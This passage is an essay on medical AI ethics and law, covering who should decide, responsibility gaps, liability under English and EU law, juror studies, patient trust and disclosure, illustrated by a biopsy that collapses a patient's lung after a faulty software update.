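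Requiring a person to decide also has fewer drawbacks here than elsewhere. Such decisions are fairly rare, there are usually days to make them, and a hospital that can run a ventilator has a doctor. So even someone who lets software set insulin doses and clear patients with chest pain has good reason to keep this decision with people. That a life depends on it is not the only reason, since a life can also depend on an automated defibrillator.

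The doctors and the family need not always follow the better predictor, because the family is there for more than accurate prediction. Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, argues that there is a limit to how much of our lives anyone or anything else can properly live for us. When the woman can no longer decide, the nearest thing to her own decision may be her choice of who decides. If she named her daughter, she may have wanted her daughter to decide, even knowing that a stranger with a formula might guess better.

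## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted decision harms a patient

Suppose the radiologist follows the software's high score. She tells the 74-year-old man that 60% of spots with such a score at her hospital turned out to be cancer, and that a needle biopsy can collapse a lung. He agrees to the biopsy. The needle collapses his lung, and because of his heart failure he spends three weeks in intensive care. The laboratory then reports that the spot was a scar, and his daughter asks who is responsible.

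### Four things the daughter might mean

The patient's daughter may be looking for someone to blame, which is fair only if that person did something wrong. She may want an explanation of what happened and why, from somebody who is obliged to give one. She may be asking who has a duty to prevent the same thing from happening to the next patient. Or she may be asking who is liable, because her father needs money for care at home.

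One person can have any of these responsibilities without the others. A surgeon whose patient dies after a flawless operation still owes the family an explanation. Since 2014, English law has required NHS hospitals to tell patients about serious harm from their care, even if nobody was at fault. An engineer who joined the software company last week cannot be to blame for the high score, but he has a strong duty to correct the fault behind it if nobody else can. In New Zealand, a public fund compensates patients for many injuries caused by treatment, and nobody has to be liable for them to receive the money.

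The complaint that "nobody is responsible" is ambiguous, because someone may still have to explain the harm, pay compensation or put things right even if nobody deserves blame.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed only if she had control over what she did and knew, or was in a position to know, what might come of it. Aristotle had a version of both conditions. He excused people who acted under force or through ignorance, unless the ignorance was their own fault.

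Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn undermine both conditions. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do and is to blame if it does harm. When a machine's behaviour comes from training, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control it well enough to deserve blame. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons by elimination, considering the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and rejecting each in turn. For the biopsy, the argument would run like this:

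1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she meets the conditions of control and knowledge.
2. The radiologist had good reason to follow the score and could not have known that it was wrong.
3. The developers tested the software properly and could not have predicted its output for this scan.
4. The hospital chose a good product and trained its staff to use it.
5. The software is not a moral agent, so it cannot deserve blame.
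6. Nobody else was involved, so nobody deserves blame for the man's injury.

Premises 2 to 4 are sometimes all true, and then nobody is to blame. A responsibility gap also requires that someone *ought* to be to blame for this kind of harm. When a patient with no known allergies reacts badly to penicillin, nobody is to blame, and nobody thinks that someone should be. Sparrow's argument about war includes such a premise, that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Medicine has no equivalent rule. If it did, hospitals would have to stop performing surgery, which can injure a patient without anyone being at fault.

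Defenders of the argument can reply that a wrong score, unlike an allergic reaction, is a mistake. But a careful radiologist working alone can also mistake a scar for cancer, and her colleagues may well agree that anyone would have done the same. The radiologist in this case did have control, since she could have suggested another scan in three months, and she knew that about 40 of every 100 such spots are harmless. She is blameless because the risk was worth taking given what she and the patient knew. The same reason excuses doctors who have never used AI.

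The argument is stronger when applied to developers. A drug company knows which kinds of reaction to look for. The developers of a neural network may not know what it responds to, as with the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos, so they may fail to foresee a whole type of mistake. But they know that networks make mistakes of unforeseen types. If they sell one without testing it on scans from several hospitals, they deserve blame, even though they could not have predicted the specific error that followed.

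### Three ways to fill the gap

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that new technology leaves a gap in responsibility. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that includes much more than angry blame. We can also demand reasons, ask for changes and consider what people should do next, and he thinks some of these responses can even be aimed at machines. This approach works well for three of the daughter's four questions, since she can demand an account from the hospital and engineers can correct the software. It is less helpful with blame, because retraining a program does not satisfy anyone who wanted a wrongdoer to feel guilty. Tigard's opponents may object that he has changed the subject, but it is unclear what his account leaves out unless they can explain why a blameless accident should have a wrongdoer.

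Another reply is that responsibility is spread over many people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. Hundreds of people may have labelled scans, trained the network, approved it, bought it and set its cut-off. A court can split a sum of money between three defendants, but blame does not divide in this way. If two people carelessly leave the same gate open, neither is only half to blame. Considering everyone involved can reveal blame that an investigator missed by looking for a single culprit, but if a hundred people each did something reasonable, their contributions do not add up to a fault.

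Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, proposed that a person of sufficiently high rank could agree in advance to be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. A hospital's medical director could make a similar promise about the lung software. The patient would then have a named person who must explain what happened and see that the hospital pays. It is doubtful that the promise would also transfer blame. A man who offers to take the blame for his brother's thefts does not make his brother any less guilty. The director would deserve blame only for something she did herself, such as accepting the role on weak evidence that the software worked.

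Such a promise has value only if the person makes it freely and has the power to act on it. A medical director can switch the software off for a month, but a trainee whose contract makes her responsible for its errors can do nothing about them. The tracing condition of meaningful human control is partly meant to address this problem.

The radiologist will probably feel dreadful anyway. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges worried in 2019 that clinicians could feel great responsibility for an error but have no power to change the system that contributed to it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Williams thought we would try to comfort the driver, but would also think less of him if he felt only what a bystander feels. Similarly, it makes sense for the radiologist to want to visit the man and apologise, and her managers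 would be wrong to treat that wish as an admission of guilt.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

Critics of current practice tend to worry more that the wrong person will be blamed than that no one will be. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator acts as a "moral crumple zone" when they are blamed for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

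One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little recent practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but the airline and the designers had set up the system so that pilots took over rarely and only in the worst conditions. A radiologist who reads 500 correct scores and is then expected to catch the error in the 501st is in a similar position.

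Tom Lawton and colleagues (2024) made the legal version of this claim in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. Usually, a clinician decides after software makes a recommendation. If the patient is harmed, suing the clinician for a bad decision is easier than proving that the software was faulty. The clinician therefore absorbs liability for errors she could not influence, as a heat sink absorbs heat.

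Doctors expect to be held responsible. For *It's still 100% on me* (2026), Mansi, Kim and colleagues interviewed 19 US physicians about an imaginary tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians wanted to use it to look after patients and colleagues, but would have avoided it because they were unsure of their own liability. In a Belgian study by Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), a radiologist described being liable for a system that radiologists can neither modify nor audit. The 16 patients interviewed for the study consistently placed responsibility on physicians, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it."

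According to the law firm Bevan Brittan's *AI in healthcare*, 34% of people in one survey would hold the individual clinician responsible if AI missed a problem, and 24% would hold the hospital responsible. Only 20% thought responsibility should be shared, and 6% chose the company that developed the product.

The claim that clinicians are liability sinks is too strong in some countries, at least for financial liability. NHS hospitals are liable for the negligence of the doctors they employ, and a state scheme covers the payments, so the radiologist would not pay damages herself. An American doctor who runs her own practice is much more exposed. But even a doctor who pays nothing may face an internal inquiry and a complaint to the General Medical Council, and may spend a year worrying about both. The patient from Liège was also asking for something slightly different from what the survey measured.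 Patients who want a physician behind the decision mostly want someone who must answer for it, and they can have that without blaming the physician.

### The World Medical Association's two commitments

In its 2025 statement, the World Medical Association seems to want physicians to be responsible, but not solely responsible. It says that final responsibility and accountability for diagnosis and treatment "must always lie with the physician". In a later clause on liability, it calls for accountability to be shared in proportion to each party's role in design, deployment and use, "rather than defaulting to a single actor alone".

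If both clauses are about blame, they conflict. If the hospital installed the wrong version of a program and the radiologist could not have noticed, her proportional share of the blame is zero, so the final blame cannot always be hers. If both clauses are about liability, whether they conflict depends largely on what "final" means. It could mean that the physician pays whatever nobody else can be made to pay, but then liability still defaults to a single actor.

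The two clauses are consistent if the first is about who must answer to the patient and the second is about blame and compensation. On this reading, the physician must explain the decision and may not reply that the software made it, while blame and compensation depend on what each party did. People often treat a builder who hires an electrician this way. The builder must deal with a homeowner's complaint about a dangerous socket, even though the bad wiring may not be his fault.

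This position is sensible, but the statement does not quite express it because both clauses use the word "accountability". The position also creates a requirement that the Association accepts only in part. To answer for a decision, the physician would need a record of what the software recommended, which version produced the recommendation and how it had performed on similar patients. The Association asks for ways to track AI recommendations and their relation to final decisions. It also wants physicians to be empowered to report incidents, and opposes making the use of AI a condition of a doctor's licence or payment. That last demand matters for fairness, because a doctor who must use a system has less control over its risks.

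The reading fails for autonomous systems. A physician who has never seen the case can explain why the hospital lets software report normal X-rays, but not why she judged this X-ray normal, because she never judged it.

### Faulty content and the rubber stamp

In 2019 the Academy divided responsibility differently, by distinguishing a clinician's misuse of a tool from faulty content supplied by its makers. Under that distinction, the question in the collapsed lung case is whether the developers are responsible, because the radiologist used the software as intended.

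Suppose a different patient does have cancer. The software gives the spot a low score, and the radiologist, who has forty scans to read, clicks "agree" without looking properly. Both the content and the operation were faulty. The Academy asked who is responsible for such "rubber stamping" but did not give an answer.

Suppose a radiologist accepts a program's all-clear without checking the scan carefully, and the patient turns out to have cancer. Who is responsible depends partly on whether a careful look would have found it. If any competent reader would have seen the cancer, the developers and the radiologist both contributed to the harm, and either could have prevented it. The software's error doesn't excuse her, since catching its errors was her job. If the cancer was too faint for anyone to see, her carelessness made no difference to this patient. She still deserves criticism for being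 careless, but it would be odd to blame her for the missed cancer.

The Academy's position also leaves out the hospital. Automation bias is so well documented that managers who allow ninety seconds for each scan can predict that doctors will accept the program's result without checking it. So can a developer whose program displays a large green "normal" before the doctor has opened the image. What looks like a user's mistake is then partly a design fault.

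Sometimes neither the content nor the operation is faulty. Suppose the company advertises that its software misses 5% of cancers, and it does miss 5%. A woman whose cancer it misses is harmed by a wrong output, but the product works as described. A careful radiologist could easily have missed the same cancer. The Academy's line leaves this woman with nobody to hold responsible, and many patients harmed by good systems will be in the same position.

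Even when the content is faulty, outsiders may be unable to show it. The Academy noted that a company may refuse to let others inspect its software for commercial reasons, and its training data for privacy reasons.

### What English law offers the patient

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a statement by a team of lawyers on how existing law applies to unintended harm. It does not bind the courts, though judges will probably take it seriously. Its main conclusion is that ordinary contract and negligence law can deal with most cases.

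A patient who sues for clinical negligence must prove that the care fell below the legal standard and caused the harm. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what she did. A later case added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. According to *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, a doctor could be found negligent for failing to understand or oversee an AI tool, and a radiologist might be found negligent for refusing to use one that is good at finding tumours. The firm advises clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they used one, what they typed and why they agreed with the output.

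If the radiologist behaved reasonably and the software was wrong, her lawyers will argue that she did not breach her duty and that the claim against her fails. The patient may have a stronger claim against the hospital. English hospitals owe patients a "non-delegable" duty, which means they remain answerable for care even if somebody else provides it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that a hospital is likely to be liable if AI causes a harm that the hospital had a duty to protect the patient against, even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used.

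It is unclear how far this liability extends. If a hospital had to pay for every wrong output, the law would hold software to a stricter standard than doctors, whose reasonable mistakes cost the hospital nothing. If it had to pay only for outputs worse than a competent doctor's, the woman in the unlucky 5% might get nothing. Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* reports that Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, counts harm without evidence of negligence among the remaining uncertainties.

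Proving causation can be difficult even when the negligence is obvious. Suppose the software misses ten cancers in a year and the radiologist approves all ten results without reading the scans carefully, when careful reading would have caught four. Her carelessness has harmed four people. But English courts ask whether the carelessness probably made a difference to each patient. If the general rate is the only evidence, each has a 40% chance of having been harmed, so all ten lose. If careful reading would have caught six, all ten would win. In 2005 the House of Lords rejected the claim of a man whose doctor's delay had cut his chance of surviving cancer from 42% to 25%, because he would probably have died anyway. Experts can usually give a better estimate for a particular patient by looking at the scan itself, but they already know where the cancer is, which can make it seem easier to spot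 than it was.

The Taskforce added that courts could sometimes ask only whether a breach "materially contributed" to the damage, as they already do for some industrial diseases. This could help a patient whose tumour grew during two successive careless delays, but not one whose cancer no reader could have seen.

### Suing the manufacturer

Patients can also sue over a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. In Great Britain they can do this under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which was written for physical goods. The law firm Clyde & Co thinks a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product but a chatbot probably does not.

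Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) summarises the European Union's new directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product even if customers only use it online. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. A manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if its own update caused it. These rules partly address the Academy's worry about closed software.

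The directive applies in Northern Ireland but not in the rest of the UK, so a patient in Belfast may soon have a claim that a patient in Liverpool lacks. The Law Commission, which advises on reform in England and Wales, proposed in October 2026 that software should count as a product there too. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) describes an unusual proposal for cases where evidence is exceptionally hard to get. The defendant could either accept that the product was defective and pay damages starting at 50%, or try to prove it was not defective. The consultation closes in January 2027, and the Commission expects to report late that year.

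Under strict liability, a patient does not have to prove that the company was careless, but must still show that the system was defective or benefit from a presumption that it was. A single wrong output is not obviously a defect, so the company is not automatically liable every time its system misreads a scan.

A hospital that has compensated a patient can try to recover the money from the developer, through its contract or under a statute on sharing liability, but the contract may protect the developer instead. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that powerful technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to those who use their systems. It argued that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. This is a good principle, and it also supports making the same party pay for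 the harm, because a company that pays for a recurring error has a motive to fix it.

### What people think of the law

The MHRA (2026), the UK's medicines and devices regulator, summarised the 761 voluntary responses to a call for evidence that it ran for the National Commission. In each group it reported, between 77% and 88% thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had gaps.

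Respondents who chose "gaps" agreed that existing laws work for most cases but leave uncertainty in some, while those who chose "insufficient" thought the laws unfit for AI. Among patients and the public, 75% chose "insufficient". About half of the health professionals also chose it, and another 36% chose "gaps". In industry, 62% chose "gaps" and 14% thought the law sufficient, so about three quarters believed it works in at least most cases. Anyone could respond, and few patients are likely to have studied negligence law, so the figures are better evidence of worry than of what is wrong with the law. Asked who should be liable, some respondents named the clinician, some the hospital and some the manufacturer, and many wanted all three to share liability.

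### How jurors judge the doctor

A judge decides these cases in England, but in the United States a jury often does, and researchers have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who use AI.

Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended non-standard care, they showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

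In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved. The share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, which is not a clear difference, and 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had overruled the AI. The lung cancer case followed the same pattern, with 65%, 64% and 79%.

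A radiologist therefore gets little legal protection when the software agrees with her, and a plaintiff can use its disagreement as evidence against her. This encourages unnecessary tests. Suppose the software marks 100 spots, of which only 10 are cancer. A radiologist who rightly dismisses 80 and wrongly dismisses 2 has spared 80 people further tests, but a jury will hear only about the two she missed. Her safest course is to follow up every mark, whatever she thinks of it, which leaves her little practical freedom to disagree with the software, even though the medical colleges insist that she should have it.

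Telling jurors how often the AI raises false alarms may be a fairly easy remedy. When Bernstein and colleagues gave participants this information, fewer sided with the patient in the brain bleed case. But the participants read a short account of the case by themselves, while a real jury would hear experts from both sides and argue about it for hours.

### The collapsed lung, after an inquiry

Suppose the hospital investigates the man's biopsy and traces it to an update the manufacturer released in March. The update found more small cancers but raised more false alarms in people with scars from old tuberculosis, such as this man, who had the disease as a boy. The manufacturer mentioned the false alarms on the ninth page of a release note. The hospital's computer department installed the update overnight, without testing it or telling the radiologists. The radiologist's figure of 60 in 100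 came from the old version. For patients like this man, the new version's high scores are right only 25 times in 100.

*Blame.* The radiologist gave him the wrong figure, but she had no reason to doubt it, so she fails the knowledge condition through no fault of her own. Whoever let the hospital install medical software without testing it had control and could have known better, and deserves most of the blame. The manufacturer deserves some, because it knew of a danger to a recognisable group of patients and put the warning where few people would read it.

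The radiologist should be the first to answer to the man and his daughter, since she recommended the biopsy and he trusted her advice. She can explain her recommendation, but the hospital has to explain the update because she cannot, and the manufacturer owes the hospital the information it needs to do so.

To prevent a recurrence, the hospital should test every update on its own old scans before staff rely on it. The manufacturer should correct the fault, or at least add a warning that appears when a patient has had tuberculosis. The radiologist should report what happened. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme already accepts reports about AI devices, though the MHRA's call for evidence suggested that some health professionals don't know this.

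The man has a good case that the hospital was negligent, but he must also show that the negligence caused his injury. This depends on his treatment threshold, which here means the chance of cancer above which he would accept a biopsy. If his threshold was 30%, he would have refused the biopsy at 25%, and the hospital must pay. If it was 10%, he would have had the same biopsy anyway, and his claim will probably fail. If he had been a patient in Dublin, with software first sold in 2027, he could also have sued the manufacturer over a defect introduced by its update.

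Without the update, the software would have been wrong about one scar, as it is about 40 in every 100 such spots, and nobody would be to blame. The radiologist would still owe the man an explanation, and the hospital should still check whether scars like his account for many of the errors. But in England he might get no money, although he was injured by a policy that benefits the hospital's other patients. Many people would find this unfair, but blaming someone would not make it fairer. A public fund like New Zealand's would pay him without requiring his daughter to accuse anyone.

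## Trust, reliance and the patient's consent

The man with the collapsed lung never asked how the software worked. He agreed to the biopsy because the radiologist recommended it and he trusted her. When his daughter learns that the hospital installed the update without testing it, she may well say that the hospital betrayed her father. She might be just as angry about the software, but it would be odd to say that it betrayed him.

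### Disappointment and betrayal

The philosopher Annette Baier explained the difference between trust and reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), using the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them. They relied on him, meaning that they predicted his behaviour and acted on the prediction. A nurse relies on a thermometer in the same way.

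Trust is a kind of reliance that someone can betray. Baier thought that when we trust people, we depend on their goodwill and accept that they could hurt us. Katherine Hawley, in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), held instead that we trust people to keep their commitments. Hawley's account fits medicine better, because a surgeon who dislikes a patient still owes him a careful operation. Baier also thought that trusting someone with a thing we care about means leaving them some discretion over how to look after it. If the man had insisted on checking every step of the radiologist's reading, he would hardly have been trusting her.

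Joshua Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) applies this distinction to hospitals. With the steps filled in, the argument is:

1. We can trust only someone who is capable of goodwill or of keeping a commitment.
2. AI systems are capable of neither, so we can rely on them but not trust them.
3. If AI replaces clinicians, or clinicians merely pass on its output, patients will have to rely on a machine where they used to trust a person.
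4. Trust does something for patients that reliance does not.
5. Replacing clinicians would therefore damage trust in medicine and leave patients worse off in that respect.

Some philosophers avoid the conclusion by defining trust differently. *Trust does not need to be human* (2021), by Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò, defines it roughly as a willingness to rely on something without checking up on it, an attitude a doctor can have to software. But this mostly changes what the word means. Patients would still lose a relationship in which somebody could betray them, and we would still have to ask whether that loss matters.

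The difference between trust and reliance could matter for practical reasons. A patient who trusts his doctor may tell her about his drinking, put up with an unpleasant treatment for longer and come back after she has made a mistake. Researchers can study whether he would do the same with a machine he merely found reliable. The difference could also matter in itself, since a frightened patient may want to be looked after by someone who has promised to do so.

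The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that patients who rely on a machine have nobody left to trust. The people who build, buy and monitor these systems can make commitments, so patients can still trust them.

### Who makes the commitment

Philip Nickel argues in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* (2022) that a clinician trusts a system when she gives it discretion over a medical question, which means letting it settle the question without checking every answer. The system's developers invite her to do this, and in doing so take on commitments to her. On Nickel's account the developers exercise the discretion through the software, so he does not have to suppose that software can be loyal. The account explains well why the radiologist in the lung case could fairly say that the manufacturer betrayed her trust. It invited her to depend on its scores, then put a warning about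 false alarms on the ninth page of a release note.

Nickel's account works less well when a company sells its product as advice for a clinician to check. The company may encourage her in its advertising to depend on the software, but tell her in the contract not to. The account also covers the clinician more fully than the patient, who gave no discretion to a company he had never heard of.

Another reply to Hatherley is that patients trust the institutions behind a system. Patients often do have a view of the health service, and polling for the UK's National Commission gives the reply some support. According to a UK government report on the Commission's research, published in June 2026, people had fairly low trust in health advice from consumer chatbots, but much more when the NHS or a health professional provided the AI. A hospital can make commitments and break them, so it can betray patients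 in Baier's sense. The danger is that the NHS name leads people to trust bad products as much as good ones.

A more radical reply is that patients need well-founded reliance and can do without trust, just as passengers rely on lifts without thinking about the engineer's goodwill. In *Before and beyond trust* (2022), Charalampia Kerasidou and colleagues argue that trust leaves people vulnerable, and that governments worried about a "public trust deficit" should work on strong, enforceable regulation instead. Trust might then follow if it was deserved.

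A patient cannot test a lung program himself. His reliance on it is well founded only if somebody has tested it and reported the results honestly, and he has to trust those people or somebody who has checked on them. Regulation reduces how much trust he needs and shifts it from his clinicians to an inspector he will never meet. That may be an improvement, but it does not show that patients can rely on the program without trusting anyone.

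### Where the chain can break

The patient trusts the radiologist, she relies on the software, and the hospital relies on the regulator to have kept unsafe software off the market. His trust in her is justified only to the extent that the software, the hospital and the regulator are reliable, and he can see very little of how they work.

A radiologist quoted by TechRound points out that the person using the AI is sometimes not the person who deals with the patient, and that radiologists do not always know what patients have told their specialists. A patient may trust the chest physician who passes on a report, without knowing that software contributed to it.

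Clinicians may also rely on a system without knowing how it currently performs. At a meeting described in the UK government report, lawyers, clinicians and regulators said that health professionals have limited access to information about a system's performance and updates. The radiologist who told the man 60 in 100 was relying on a version of the software that the hospital had already replaced.

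A patient who assumes that the regulator has approved the AI tool their doctor uses may be wrong. Many AI products are in the lowest risk class because their makers declared them to be, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. HTN also reports that the MHRA does not regulate some AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, as medical devices. About 40% of UK family doctors use such scribes, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*.

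If each of the three links is sound 95% of the time and they fail independently, all three will be sound only about 86% of the time. A broken link need not hurt anyone, because a good doctor corrects a scribe's mistakes. But the patient was counting on the approval to protect him, and in these cases the doctor does so instead.

### Why more trust is not always better

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that aiming for more trust makes little sense. Trust is an attitude people have, while trustworthiness is whether a person or institution deserves it. We should want people to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. If the lung software works well for most patients but badly for those who have had tuberculosis, a campaign that raised everyone's trust equally would harm the patients who have had tuberculosis.

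Experiments show how easily trust can change while trustworthiness stays the same. In two studies published together as *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde gave 2,280 people medical advice to read. The researchers attributed identical advice to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor using AI. Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic when AI was mentioned, and were less willing to follow it. In 2025, the same researchers showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. Participants thought slightly less of doctors who were said to use AI, even if only for paperwork.

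These participants may have been responding rationally. Someone who knows nothing else about a doctor may take her use of AI as a sign that she is in a hurry. But the advice in the first experiment was equally good under all three labels, so the quality of the advice could not explain the difference in trust.

In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Christopher Robertson and colleagues asked 2,675 Americans to imagine having symptoms of leukaemia or sleep apnoea and to choose between a human specialist and an AI clinic. After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% the AI. The odds of choosing the AI rose by 48% if the family doctor in the story said it had proved more accurate, and by 25% if she presented it as the established and easy choice. In a group where 47% would otherwise choose the AI, the share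 would rise to about 57% and 53% respectively.

Both sentences raised willingness to use the AI, but only one gave the patient a reason to use it. A hospital that measured success by how many patients accepted AI would count both as successes. This is a risk for the British government's plans. One of their ten priorities is "strengthening transparency and public confidence", according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), but transparency about a bad product ought to reduce confidence in it.

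### What patients say and what they do

As part of the National Commission's research, Ipsos polled 2,214 UK adults from randomly sampled addresses in December 2025. Over a quarter did not know where the NHS uses AI. Support was highest for administrative tasks and lowest for deciding who should be seen first, and it was lower for every use without human oversight. The Health Foundation, a research charity, also surveyed 8,000 people online in 2025 and found that they strongly preferred to be told when AI is used, especially where the risks are higher.

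People's behaviour only partly matches these answers. The same research found that use of chatbots for health advice is already widespread, particularly among younger people, although trust in chatbots is fairly low. Yet in the Health Foundation's survey, people aged 16 to 24 tended to be less supportive of AI in the NHS than others. Many people seem to rely on chatbots without much trusting them, perhaps because chatbots are free and always available, and people may also expect more of a hospital than of an app.

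A review for the Commission screened 503 papers on UK attitudes and included 32, most of which were based on hypothetical situations. People's opinions about such situations can change once they know more, which is a good reason to hold longer discussions. The Health Foundation and Ipsos held these with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. The participants' top priority was accuracy, and they considered human oversight a critical condition, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

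Those two wishes can conflict, since a doctor who reviews a very accurate system may add more errors than she removes. A Danish study by Thomas Ploug and colleagues, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), suggests that many people would put the doctor first. The researchers asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between hospitals whose AI systems differed in six ways, then estimated how much each feature affected the choices. A physician's final responsibility for treatment carried 46.8% of the weight, explanations 27.3%, and testing for discrimination 14.8%. Accuracy counted for less than any of these. However, such weights depend on the options offered, and accuracy will seem to matter little if every system on the list is fairly accurate. The respondents may also have valued a doctor's responsibility because they assumed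 it makes treatment safer.

Patients' openness with their doctors may matter more than their answers to opinion polls. Eastern Eye reports a University of Edinburgh study which found that patients could be less likely to disclose sensitive information, such as a history of substance abuse, if they knew that AI was processing the consultation. If a patient does not mention heavy drinking, neither the doctor nor the software will find it in the notes, and the doctor may prescribe a drug that is unsafe with alcohol.

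Gale Lucas and colleagues found contrary evidence in an older experiment, reported in *It's only a computer* (2014). They had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen, and told some that a computer was running the interview and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves.

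The two findings may be compatible. The computer in the experiment replaced a human listener who might have disapproved, whereas the AI in a consultation records a patient who still has to face the doctor while wondering where the recording will go. If that is the explanation, clear limits on who can use the recording should help patients speak freely more than a friendlier software voice would. This explanation also counts against Hatherley's assumption that patients always need a trusted person to speak freely, but only for the part of medicine that consists of answering questions.

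### Whether to tell the patient

These results give hospitals a motive not to tell patients about AI, since silence might seem kinder if disclosure lowers trust in good advice and leads patients to withhold information. By Baier's test, a relationship of trust is sound, roughly, if it would survive each side's learning what the other is depending on. A patient's trust fails this test if he confides in his doctor only because he does not know that software is recording him. He should also be the one to decide who hears what he confides, because the secret is his.

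Doctors do not necessarily have to tell patients about every program they use, and few patients would want a full list. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) raises the problem of older decision support, such as software that reads heart tracings, which was in use long before current AI systems. UK courts have held since 2015 that doctors must tell patients about a treatment's risks, and about reasonable alternatives, if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider them significant. This rule does not settle whether doctors must disclose their use of an AI system, because the system is not a treatment and is not obviously a risk.

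The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* takes a middle position on what patients should be told about AI. It starts from the right to informed consent in the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights, and argues that a system that talks to patients should at least identify itself as artificial. It treats other cases as harder. Doctors consult charts and X-rays without discussing each one with the patient, but software that interprets a scan and classifies the findings may be different because it supplies something like clinical expertise.

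The analysis also warns that hospitals often classify software that ranks patients by risk as "operational", meaning that it helps to run the hospital and is not part of anyone's care. Hospitals need not tell patients about software with this label. Yet some hospitals have asked patients for explicit consent to a system that identifies those at risk of dying within 48 hours. Whether patients are told about a system can therefore depend on which department classified it.

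A better test is whether the patient could use the information. If the radiologist tells the man that software marked the spot, he can ask how well it works for people like him, or mention that he had tuberculosis as a boy. She can hardly avoid telling him anyway, because the score is her reason for recommending the biopsy. If a cardiologist reads every heart tracing herself and glances at the computer's reading afterwards, the patient has much less to ask about or object to.

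The National Commission seems to want something similar. Patients and the public asked it for involvement, consent and clarity, while professionals wanted a proportionate approach to explaining AI, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Eastern Eye describes the result as a possible "right to know" when AI is involved. The MHRA uses the weaker phrase "expectation to be informed", and also describes a way for the public to look up safety information about particular products. A patient can complain that somebody has violated a right, but it is less clear what he can do about an unmet expectation. The MHRA has accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations, but Burges Salmon note that this does not immediately change the law.

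### Whether the patient may refuse

Adults who can decide for themselves may refuse any treatment, even for bad reasons. That right does not by itself entitle them to refuse AI. A patient who refuses an operation asks only to be left alone, but one who refuses an AI reading still wants a reading, and a radiologist has to find the time to do it. Patients do not usually have a right to choose their doctor's methods. For example, a patient who wants his appendix removed can't insist that the surgeon work without a textbook.

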